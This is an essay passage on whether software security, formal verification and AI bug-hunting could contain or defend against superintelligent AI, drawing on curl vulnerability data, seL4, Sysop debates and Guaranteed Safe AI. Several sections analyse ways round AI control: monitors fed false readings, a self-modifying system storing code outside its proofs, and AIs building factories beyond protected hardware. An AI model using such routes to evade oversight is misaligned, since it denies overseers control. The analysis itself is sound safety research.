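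### How well can AI write code with proofs?

The largest benchmark of this ability is from September 2025. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs that they met them. They call this *vericoding*, in contrast with "vibe coding", where someone describes a program in ordinary language and hopes that the result is right. They used three systems for writing verified programs:

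| System | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, for the language Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof to an automatic solver, and the author supplies hints only where the solver gets stuck. In Lean, the author usually has to write out much more of the argument. The problem sets also differ, so the table doesn't measure only the difference between these systems. On the easier task of completing the proof of an existing Dafny program, the best model score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

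High scores could come from weak specifications. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require the output to be in order but not to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would then pass. Bursuc and colleagues found that adding a description in ordinary language didn't significantly improve the scores, but this doesn't rule out weak specifications. The proof checker doesn't use the description, so it would accept the empty list with or without one.

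One can work out how much damage weak specifications might do. Suppose that a share *w* of them are too weak, and that the models passed every one of those. If the overall score is *s*, the score on the sound specifications is

(*s* − *w*)/(1 − *w*).

If a fifth of the specifications are weak and all of those tasks were solved, excluding them lowers the Dafny score from 82% to about 78% and the Lean score from 27% to about 9%. Weak specifications could therefore explain most of the Lean score, but they could explain most of the Dafny score only if the majority of the Dafny specifications were weak.

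Two smaller Lean benchmarks from 2025 also tested whether models could write the specification. In CLEVER, the model had to write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference version, so it couldn't choose an easy one. Models completed the whole process for at most one of 161 problems. In Verina, which has 189 problems, the best model wrote a sound and complete specification about half the time and found a valid proof on its first try less than 5% of the time.

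The proof scores are now badly out of date. AI agents have since written and verified the ZIP library lean-zip, and under a human expert's supervision, Claude has written the proof checker con-leche and proved it consistent. So finding proofs is probably no longer the main obstacle to verifying programs of that size.

Models may improve more slowly at writing specifications than at writing proofs, because a proof checker can immediately flag an invalid proof but not a wrong specification. The curl maintainers' verdicts show the same difficulty in ordinary security work, since a model that can't identify which bugs matter to curl's users would also struggle to write curl's security policy.

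lean-zip and con-leche are also very small compared with a browser or an operating system. If proof effort grows with size as steeply as the seL4 studies suggest, cheap AI labour alone won't be enough to verify a system like Linux in its current form.

### Do flaws run out?

Most software has not been proven free of flaws, so its security depends on whether searching can eventually find and remove them all. AI searches are beginning to provide evidence about whether the flaws are almost endless, as in Anderson's reliability law, or few enough to find them all.

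The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, argued in 2026 that a model searching the same code repeatedly eventually runs out of different paths through the program and different lines of thought. After that, he wrote, the model's intelligence limits what it can find. He was rejecting a comparison with *proof of work*, the guessing contest behind Bitcoin, in which enough guesses always succeed, so whoever has the most computers wins.

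Suppose a model has a probability *r* of finding a particular flaw in each search. Its chance of finding the flaw at least once in *M* independent searches is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴹ. If *r* is 1%, 300 searches give a 95% chance. If the model can't understand the flaw, *r* is practically zero, and no feasible number of searches will help.

His example was the OpenBSD flaw. To identify it, a model has to work out that a missing check, a number that overflows and a branch that seems impossible to reach are dangerous together. The weak models he tried reported the missing check and the overflow but didn't connect them. Somewhat stronger models were *less* likely to report a problem, because they recognised that each defect was harmless alone.

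AISLE, a security startup, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to show off Mythos Preview. One could test such claims by also giving the models the repaired code, where a model that can recognise the flaw should no longer report it.

If antirez is right, a defender needs only a model as good as the attacker's, not a smarter one as the parity argument requires. The defender could search until the model finds no more flaws, fix them all, and only then release the program. The attacker's model would find nothing either. But this works only if equally capable models find the same flaws and a stronger model finds every flaw that a weaker one does.

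An accidental experiment on curl suggests that software can still have vulnerabilities when leading AI tools find none. On 24 August 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos couldn't find any more problems and that OpenAI's security tool had no findings listed. AISLE then ran its own system on curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE submitted 29 findings and that within days curl's team had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort works for AISLE, which has a product to sell, but Stenberg had published the other tools' results beforehand, and curl's maintainers judged AISLE's findings.

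Then Anthropic reported a much worse flaw, the first since 2023 that curl had rated high severity. Stenberg (2026), in his weekly email of 16 October, says that an attacker could use it to run code on someone else's machine, though only if the victim had a long run of bad luck. A newer model, a different method or a recent change to curl might explain why the August scan hadn't found it. But Mythos's empty result in August didn't mean that curl had no serious flaws left to find.

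The number of vulnerabilities that curl publishes hasn't clearly fallen either. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) gives the June figure, and Stenberg (2026), in his weekly email of 5 December, gives the number waiting for the next release. The others come from Stenberg's release announcements:

| Release in 2026 | Vulnerabilities | Weeks since previous release | Vulnerabilities per week |
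|---|---|---|---|
| April | 8 | 7 | 1.1 |
| June | 18 | 8 | 2.3 |
| September | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| October | 24 | 6 | 4.0 |
| December (due on the 9th) | 19 | 8 | 2.4 |

The September figure is low partly because the team took no reports in July. The whole series also depends on how many people were searching, and that number rose during the year, so the series can't show how many flaws are left. If twice as many people search and find the same number of flaws, flaws may well be getting harder to find.

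There are a few signs that it is. Stenberg wrote in his October slides that new findings tend to be less serious and that the wave will probably slow down eventually. In his weekly email of 21 November, Stenberg (2026) wrote that curl had received eight reports in one week of November and confirmed none. Two weeks later Anthropic's scanner sent another 25 and rated them all low.

Stenberg has proposed a better test, which is how old each flaw is when someone reports it. Once the tools have cleared out the old flaws, they should find only recent ones, and the average age should fall towards zero. In April it hadn't begun to fall, and the June release fixed a flaw from March 2001. However, this test can mislead for a while, because a better tool first finds old flaws that earlier tools missed, which raises the average age even though the code is improving.

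Firefox is harder to judge. Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find 271 vulnerabilities in the spring, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 more that nobody had disclosed, so the first search hadn't found them all. Monthly counts are hard to compare because Mozilla used to group many internally discovered memory flaws into one public entry and now publishes each separately, as Braun and Kerschbaumer explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026). The number of published Linux vulnerabilities was still rising steeply in September, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026).

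Duplicate reports can give a rough estimate of how many flaws there are in total. Suppose two people search independently and find 50 flaws each, 40 of which are the same. The second person found 80% of the flaws that the first person found, so the second person probably found about 80% of all the flaws, which would make the total about 63. Maintainers see many duplicates. etn.se's *New problem* reports that the same flaw may be reported several days in a row, and in Anthropic's ledger the number of duplicates rose from two in September to about 1,670 in November.

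But many of these searchers use the same few models, so their searches aren't independent. They will all find the flaws that are easy for those models and miss the rest, which makes the estimated total too low. AISLE's results on curl illustrate this, since they came from a system that worked differently.

Even if the old flaws run out, programmers keep adding new ones. Over the past year curl's developers have made about ten changes a day, and many newcomers now write theirs with AI. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, began a plan in October 2025 to expand its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it had decided it would need a thirtyfold increase. The amount of code may not grow as fast as capacity, but a great deal of new software is clearly coming, and most of it will get far less scrutiny than curl does.

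New code has an advantage over old code because its developers can search it for flaws before anyone depends on it. The curl team already uses AI tools to review changes before accepting them. If most developers did the same and fixed what the tools found, the number of flaws could fall even as the amount of code grew. At present, there are too few people to assess the findings and make the repairs.

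## Would the security hold if the attacker were a superintelligence too?

The parity argument implies safety only while the software's author is cleverer than every attacker. A superintelligence writing software for human customers would start with a huge lead, but would lose it once somebody built another equally capable one. If somebody later built a better one, the old software would have to withstand an attacker more capable than its author.

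### Human, equal and superior attackers

Suppose the author relies on searching for flaws and fixing them. Under Anderson's reliability law, flaws turn up at a rate of *k*/*t* per hour after *t* hours of searching. If the author continued for another *s* hours, it would expect to find *k* ln(1 + *s*/*t*) more. An attacker who does the same amount of the same kind of searching on the finished program should find about as many. If flaws turn up independently, the attacker's chance of finding at least one is

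1 − (*t*/(*t* + *s*))ᵏ.

Setting *k* to 1 matches the engineers' rule that getting a million hours between failures takes a million hours of testing. The formula then simplifies to *s*/(*t* + *s*), so the chance of a breach is the attacker's share of all the searching by both sides.

A proof lowers *k* by removing whole families of flaw before anyone searches. The table compares an author who only searches with one whose proof removes 99% of the flaws and one whose proof removes them all:

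| Attacker | Attacker's searching, relative to the author's | Search only (*k* = 1) | 99% removed by proof (*k* = 0.01) | All removed by proof (*k* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | One millionth | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 0 |
| An equal | The same | 50% | 0.7% | 0 |
| A later, better mind | 1,000 times as much | 99.9% | 6.7% | 0 |

A superintelligence can secure its software well enough against humans by searching it for flaws. Against an equally capable attacker, the odds are nominally even, but the actual odds depend on how similarly the two think. If they get stuck in the same places, as antirez's account of AI bug-hunting suggests, the attacker may find nothing. An attacker that thinks differently may find many flaws, as AISLE's system did in curl after two leading tools had found none.

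Searching for flaws will almost certainly fail to protect the software against a later and better mind. Even a 99.9% chance of failure may be too low an estimate, because the formula treats the better mind as merely faster, and it might immediately recognise a flaw that the software's author could never have understood. The author can keep searching and releasing repairs, but a repair can't recover secrets that have already leaked.

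The zeros in the last column don't depend on the attacker's ability. But they cover only what the specification rules out, and only attackers who stay within the threat model. A later attacker might discover a physical effect or a mathematical shortcut that the software's author had unknowingly assumed didn't exist. The theorem would still be true, but it wouldn't cover attacks that used the discovery.

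### Must a guardian out-think everyone it guards?

The Sysop is a particularly hard case, because its subjects would live with its software forever and could keep improving themselves. In March 2001 Yudkowsky was challenging critics to name one concrete thing that people should be able to do but a Sysop wouldn't allow. Fehlinger (2001) replied that to prevent conspiracies, a Sysop would have to out-think any group of its subjects, not just each one. The subjects would want to grow in power or in numbers, so the Sysop would have to keep growing too, perhaps forever. Fehlinger asked what would happen if the Sysop changed unexpectedly and needed a "mid-Eternity course correction".

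If the Sysop relies on searching, the formula supports Fehlinger. With *k* = 1, the Sysop must do at least 99 times as much searching as all the conspirators combined to keep the chance of a breach below 1%. A million subjects, each a thousandth as capable as the Sysop, could together do a thousand times as much searching as it does.

Yudkowsky replied two hours later but didn't address the point about groups. He thought that pressures strong enough to break the arrangement were "totally implausible", and that if they did arise, anyone who wanted to could leave.

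In a related objection that August, Sandberg compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who can't rule well without accurate knowledge of what everybody wants. He argued that a guardian would have to process about as much information as the whole society did. It would then be a large part of that society and would need to be watched too. Whenever anything else became more complex, the guardian would have to become more complex as well. Sandberg concluded that either growth would have to stop or society would end up inside a system that spent most of its resources monitoring itself.

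Whether that follows depends on how much watching costs. Suppose that watching a system takes a fraction *c* of the computing power that the system uses, and that the guardian also watches itself. If society uses *S* and the guardian uses *W*, then *W* = *c*(*S* + *W*), which gives

*W* = *cS*/(1 − *c*).

If *c* is 1%, the guardian needs about 1% as much computing power as society. If *c* is 50%, it needs as much as everybody else combined and uses half of that on itself. As *c* approaches 100%, the computing power it needs grows without limit. Sandberg assumed *c* would be large, which is reasonable for a guardian that tries to predict what everyone will do. A guardian that only checks requests against a list of permissions, as an operating-system kernel does, could have a very small *c*.

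Atkins replied that the Sysop had to match only the intelligence, not the total capacity, of the most complex single entity in its territory. It could examine each new thing once, store a "recipe" for dealing with it, and send copies of itself wherever society spread. Atkins therefore expected the overhead to stay fairly stable.

Copies address the capacity problem well, but stored recipes would help much less against attackers, who can change a design just enough that the recipe no longer fits. If a guardian depends on searching, matching the most complex single entity isn't enough either, because a coalition can search more than any of its members. A guardian that depends on a proved barrier, as seL4 does, doesn't need to match its subjects, whether they act alone or together.

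Two papers from 2026 revive the objection in mathematical form. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* traces a limit on verification to a mismatch between what a formal system can describe and how much information the thing being verified contains. More computing power doesn't remove this limit. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues that passing verification up a chain of increasingly capable supervisors reproduces the same obstruction at every level.

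These results are a problem for a guardian that must certify any mind it encounters, but they don't rule out simple proofs about complex programs. For example, a program may contain a table of a billion patternless numbers, and a one-line bounds check can still guarantee that it never writes outside its buffer.

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, proposes a network of watchers instead of a single guardian. The watchers would monitor one another and act quickly against any that malfunction. This avoids the need for one mind that outgrows everybody else, and it is close to what Sandberg wanted, a future without a central protector. But the paper acknowledges that only the rules other systems enforce will limit AIs at large, and that this enforcement depends on the security of the underlying platforms. If all the watchers run on the same flawed platform, a sufficiently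 capable attacker could take control of all of them.

### Can security make intelligence irrelevant?

Nick Szabo thought that with good enough security, it wouldn't matter whether the attacker or the defender was smarter. In the passage that Dai quotes in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, Szabo takes as his model encryption built on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If such functions exist, he wrote, no computer, classical or quantum, can crack that encryption.

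The reasoning is sound, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a quantum computer might be able to reverse a function that ordinary computers can't. A proof about a program can give a stronger guarantee than Szabo's model. Unlimited computing power would let an attacker break ordinary encryption by trying every key, but it wouldn't let them make a message overflow the corrected copying routine.

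Dai doubted that protection against malicious software would ever become as strong as encryption. He pointed to a 2004 technical report on "virus safe computing" for Windows XP. Eight years later, malicious software could still easily compromise the latest operating systems. That is better evidence of what the industry had delivered by 2012 than of what is possible. Peterson and colleagues argue that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can use only the resources for which it holds an unforgeable token. But they say a multi-trillion-dollar industry has already built on insecure foundations, and very few people will rebuild everything from scratch.

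Szabo answered in the comments that the two most important subjects for anyone worried about superintelligence were computer security and law. He described law as the work of millions of people over more than a millennium. He thought talk of a computer's "goals" was too vague to be useful, and suggested studying *postconditions* instead, which are statements that must be true when a program finishes. Other software could ignore the output of any program that had violated its postconditions.

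Another commenter objected that the weak are easier to restrain than the strong. Laws work on most people because the police and army are more powerful than they are, so civilian control of the military might be a better comparison. Even ordinary regulation often fails against capable opponents, as when financiers find ways around new rules. I'd add that postconditions have the same problem as any specification, since a hostile program can satisfy all of them and still do harm that nobody thought to rule out.

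Dai's other objection was that a superintelligence might argue people out of their own goals, which computer security can't prevent. He also called a benevolent AI an "offensive approach" to security, meaning that it would take over the world instead of defending one part of it. The Sysop fits this description, and its best protection against a superior attacker might be to stop anybody from building one.

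### "Just wait longer"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks every security system will eventually fail. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, propose this as a "Fundamental Theorem of Security". If a system hasn't failed yet, they advise, "just wait longer". They list picked locks, escapes from maximum-security prisons, bribed police officers, forged money and hacked computers, and assert that every security system in history has eventually failed.

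The paper offers examples rather than a proof, and its advice to keep waiting means no observation could refute its claim. Many of the examples, such as the bribed police officers, are evidence only against the claim of total security.

The paper's list of AI achievements includes a good counterexample. In 2007 computers learned to play checkers perfectly. No superintelligence can ever beat a perfect player within the rules, because there is no winning line to find. It could still attack from outside the game, by cutting the power or tampering with the machine.

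A risk that never reaches zero does not guarantee eventual failure. If a system has a 1% chance of failing in its first year, and the chance halves every year after that, the total risk over an unlimited future is less than 2%. Failure is certain only if the yearly risks add up to infinity. They do if the risk stays constant. They also could if attackers keep getting smarter and the defence depends on having searched for flaws harder than they have, and failure could then come quickly.

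Yampolskiy's stronger point is that if a superintelligence escapes human control, there may be no chance to repair the damage. Even a 2% lifetime risk might then be far too high. Ordinary security work, by contrast, aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, and a bank can refund a customer after a theft.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs a later version of Yampolskiy's argument, in which permanently controlling a superintelligence is like building a "perpetual safety machine". The most complex software ever made would have to have no bugs for a century or more. Formal verification could approach certainty without reaching it, and a self-modifying system could store part of its code in the outside world, where proofs about its internal code wouldn't cover it.

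That last point is a serious objection to proofs about how a mind will behave, since the mind may later read its notes and change. It is a much weaker objection to a proof about confinement. A program running on seL4 can fetch new instructions from anywhere, but it can still act only through the same kernel calls, and the proof covers every sequence of them.

### The case for provable safety

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro use perpetual motion for the opposite purpose. They want to build hardware on which running a forbidden program would be as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. They argue that people should rely on proofs because even a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible.

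Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme extends proof-carrying code to machinery. A drone, a chip factory or a machine that makes DNA would not act until secure hardware had checked a proof that the action met agreed rules. To spread an engineered virus, for example, a terrorist would have to get past the design software, the computers running it, the DNA machine and the drones, each with its own check. The hardware would also erase its secret keys if it detected tampering. They acknowledge, however, that an attacker could trigger the erasure deliberately to disable a machine.

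An AI could write both the code and the proof, as long as it didn't write the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker of 300 lines. Checking the proof reverses the parity argument, because the weaker side no longer needs to find the stronger side's mistakes. In 1998 Yudkowsky could only guess whether a vastly greater mind could hide a flaw from a lesser one. If the checker is sound, the greater mind can't hide any flaw that the specification rules out.

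Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's *completeness* theorem (not his incompleteness theorems) to argue that only proof is enough. This theorem implies that a statement has a proof if it is true under every interpretation of the axioms. Because computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find.

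The same conclusion follows more simply for a fully described finite machine, because checking every state would itself be a proof. But a violation can exist that nobody can find. Every system that uses a 128-bit key has an input that breaks it, the key itself, and a superintelligence may be no better than anyone else at guessing a random number. So the lack of a proof is a good reason to worry about a smarter attacker, but it doesn't show that the attacker will succeed.

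### Does the proof reach the physical world?

Most published criticism concerns the machinery rather than the mathematics. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that people prove things about symbols and have to hope the world matches. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing, but they didn't prove that the rover would land. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

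Biology is much harder. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell. A commenter called this argument unfair, because the proposals include narrower guarantees, such as a machine that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. That goal is much more practical, but it wouldn't stop a superintelligence that designed a pathogen nobody had listed.

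Another commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* drew what I think is the most useful distinction in this dispute, between proving that a program will resist attacks and proving that it will never harm anything else. The first is difficult but looks achievable, because the proof is about the program itself. The second is harder because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database on the other side of the world, and nobody can rule that out without a description of every such database. A superintelligence could plausibly secure its own software long before anyone could certify that its actions elsewhere were harmless.

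*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader plan, which is to check an AI's actions against a safety specification and a mathematical model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes a similar complaint about this plan in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that it only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality.

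*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues that a model can be true without being exact. If it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, engineers can rely on that limit without knowing the temperature. A monitor can compare the model with what happens and switch to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. The guarantee can also be a limit on probability, such as at most a 1% chance of overheating.

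Dullien's proof for his toy server holds whichever single unprotected bit the attacker flips, but not if the attacker can flip two. A cautious model can cover many attacks that its author never imagined, provided they stay within its limits. A superior attacker will look for a way to exceed those limits, and may also feed the monitor false readings.

Yudkowsky now puts much more weight on this weakness than he did in 2000, when he told den Otter that offence would not win in software. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the real world works. Proving a mind benevolent is much harder than proving a kernel correct, but the page's example of Rowhammer applies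 to both.

Omohundro accepted many of Dickson's specific points but not the conclusion. He replied that engineers should design systems they can verify, instead of trying to verify existing ones. The aim is to prove that adversaries "in a specified class" can't break specified rules. This claim is limited to a threat model and is much more defensible than the talk of guaranteed control in the 2023 paper.

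A commenter then asked about an AI that built its own factories underground or in space, beyond the protected machinery. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge". He wrote that he had designs for a safe final state, but that they required every AI to run under a single proven infrastructure. This is close to the Sysop, with proofs in place of a benevolent mind. It also leaves open how to reach that state before a hidden rival does.

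More recent work has focused on software, where the case for proof is strongest. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that his team was verifying the messaging app Signal. He also conjectured that the smarter a neural network becomes, the more of its knowledge it can turn into verified programs. If so, people could use a superintelligence's discoveries without running the superintelligence in their machines. The conjecture is untested for superintelligence, and some of what a superintelligence knows may not be expressible in a program that anyone can specify.

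ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million British research programme, narrowed its focus in May 2026 to verification tools and cybersecurity. It now funds teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs under stated threat models. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, predicts that AI will make such proofs practical on a large scale but says they can't eliminate every risk. In May 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, rejected the view that AI bug-hunting would make secure code impossible. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* describes his proposal for a highly secure core with less important parts isolated around it, similar to the design used on the Little Bird helicopter.

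### What would a perfect defence protect?

An unbreakable defence would protect whoever was inside, including people who ought to be stopped. Yudkowsky raised this in *Creating Friendly AI* in discussing Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. In the novel, most people are uploaded minds living in "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across that each hold trillions of citizens. Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explains why everyone has become peaceful. A single aggressor is enough to start a war, and in the twentieth century weapons had improved much faster than shields. He wrote that the contest between attack and defence at the limit of technology "could go either way".

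If a superintelligent attacker can beat a superintelligent defender, the danger grows with the number of superintelligences. Yudkowsky imagined them appearing one after another, most of them good, until one was an aggressor and consumed everybody who wasn't already behind an impregnable defence. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new superintelligence has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one among 300 is about 95%.

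If defence wins, the polises are safe from one another, but their inhabitants may still be in danger from their own rulers. Yudkowsky described a "hell polis", where a ruling class creates and tortures trillions of victims. On the assumption that defence wins, no outsider could break in to stop the torture, however powerful.

A hell polis would need a physical defence that nobody can overcome as well as flawless software, because outsiders could otherwise destroy the computer or cut off its power. But software that leaked nothing could hide what was happening inside, and outsiders who don't know about a crime are unlikely to intervene.

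These two dangers were Yudkowsky's main reasons for expecting a Sysop. One operating system beneath every polis would stop aggressors from attacking their neighbours and tyrants from torturing their citizens. He expected the Sysop to remain present even on an Earth whose inhabitants had rejected advanced technology, so that nobody could create a mind on a home computer and torment it.

However, the Sysop would itself be a polis with unbreakable defences, so Yudkowsky's argument about the hell polis applies to it too. If its policy were cruel or mistaken, nobody outside could help its victims. His answer was to get the Sysop's goals right, though he accepted that a benevolent AI might choose several independent civilisations instead if concentrating power proved too dangerous.

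Fehlinger asked whether the Sysop's subjects could leave for a universe of their own. A right to leave would protect them from a bad Sysop, but it would also let a tyrant take victims somewhere no Sysop could reach.
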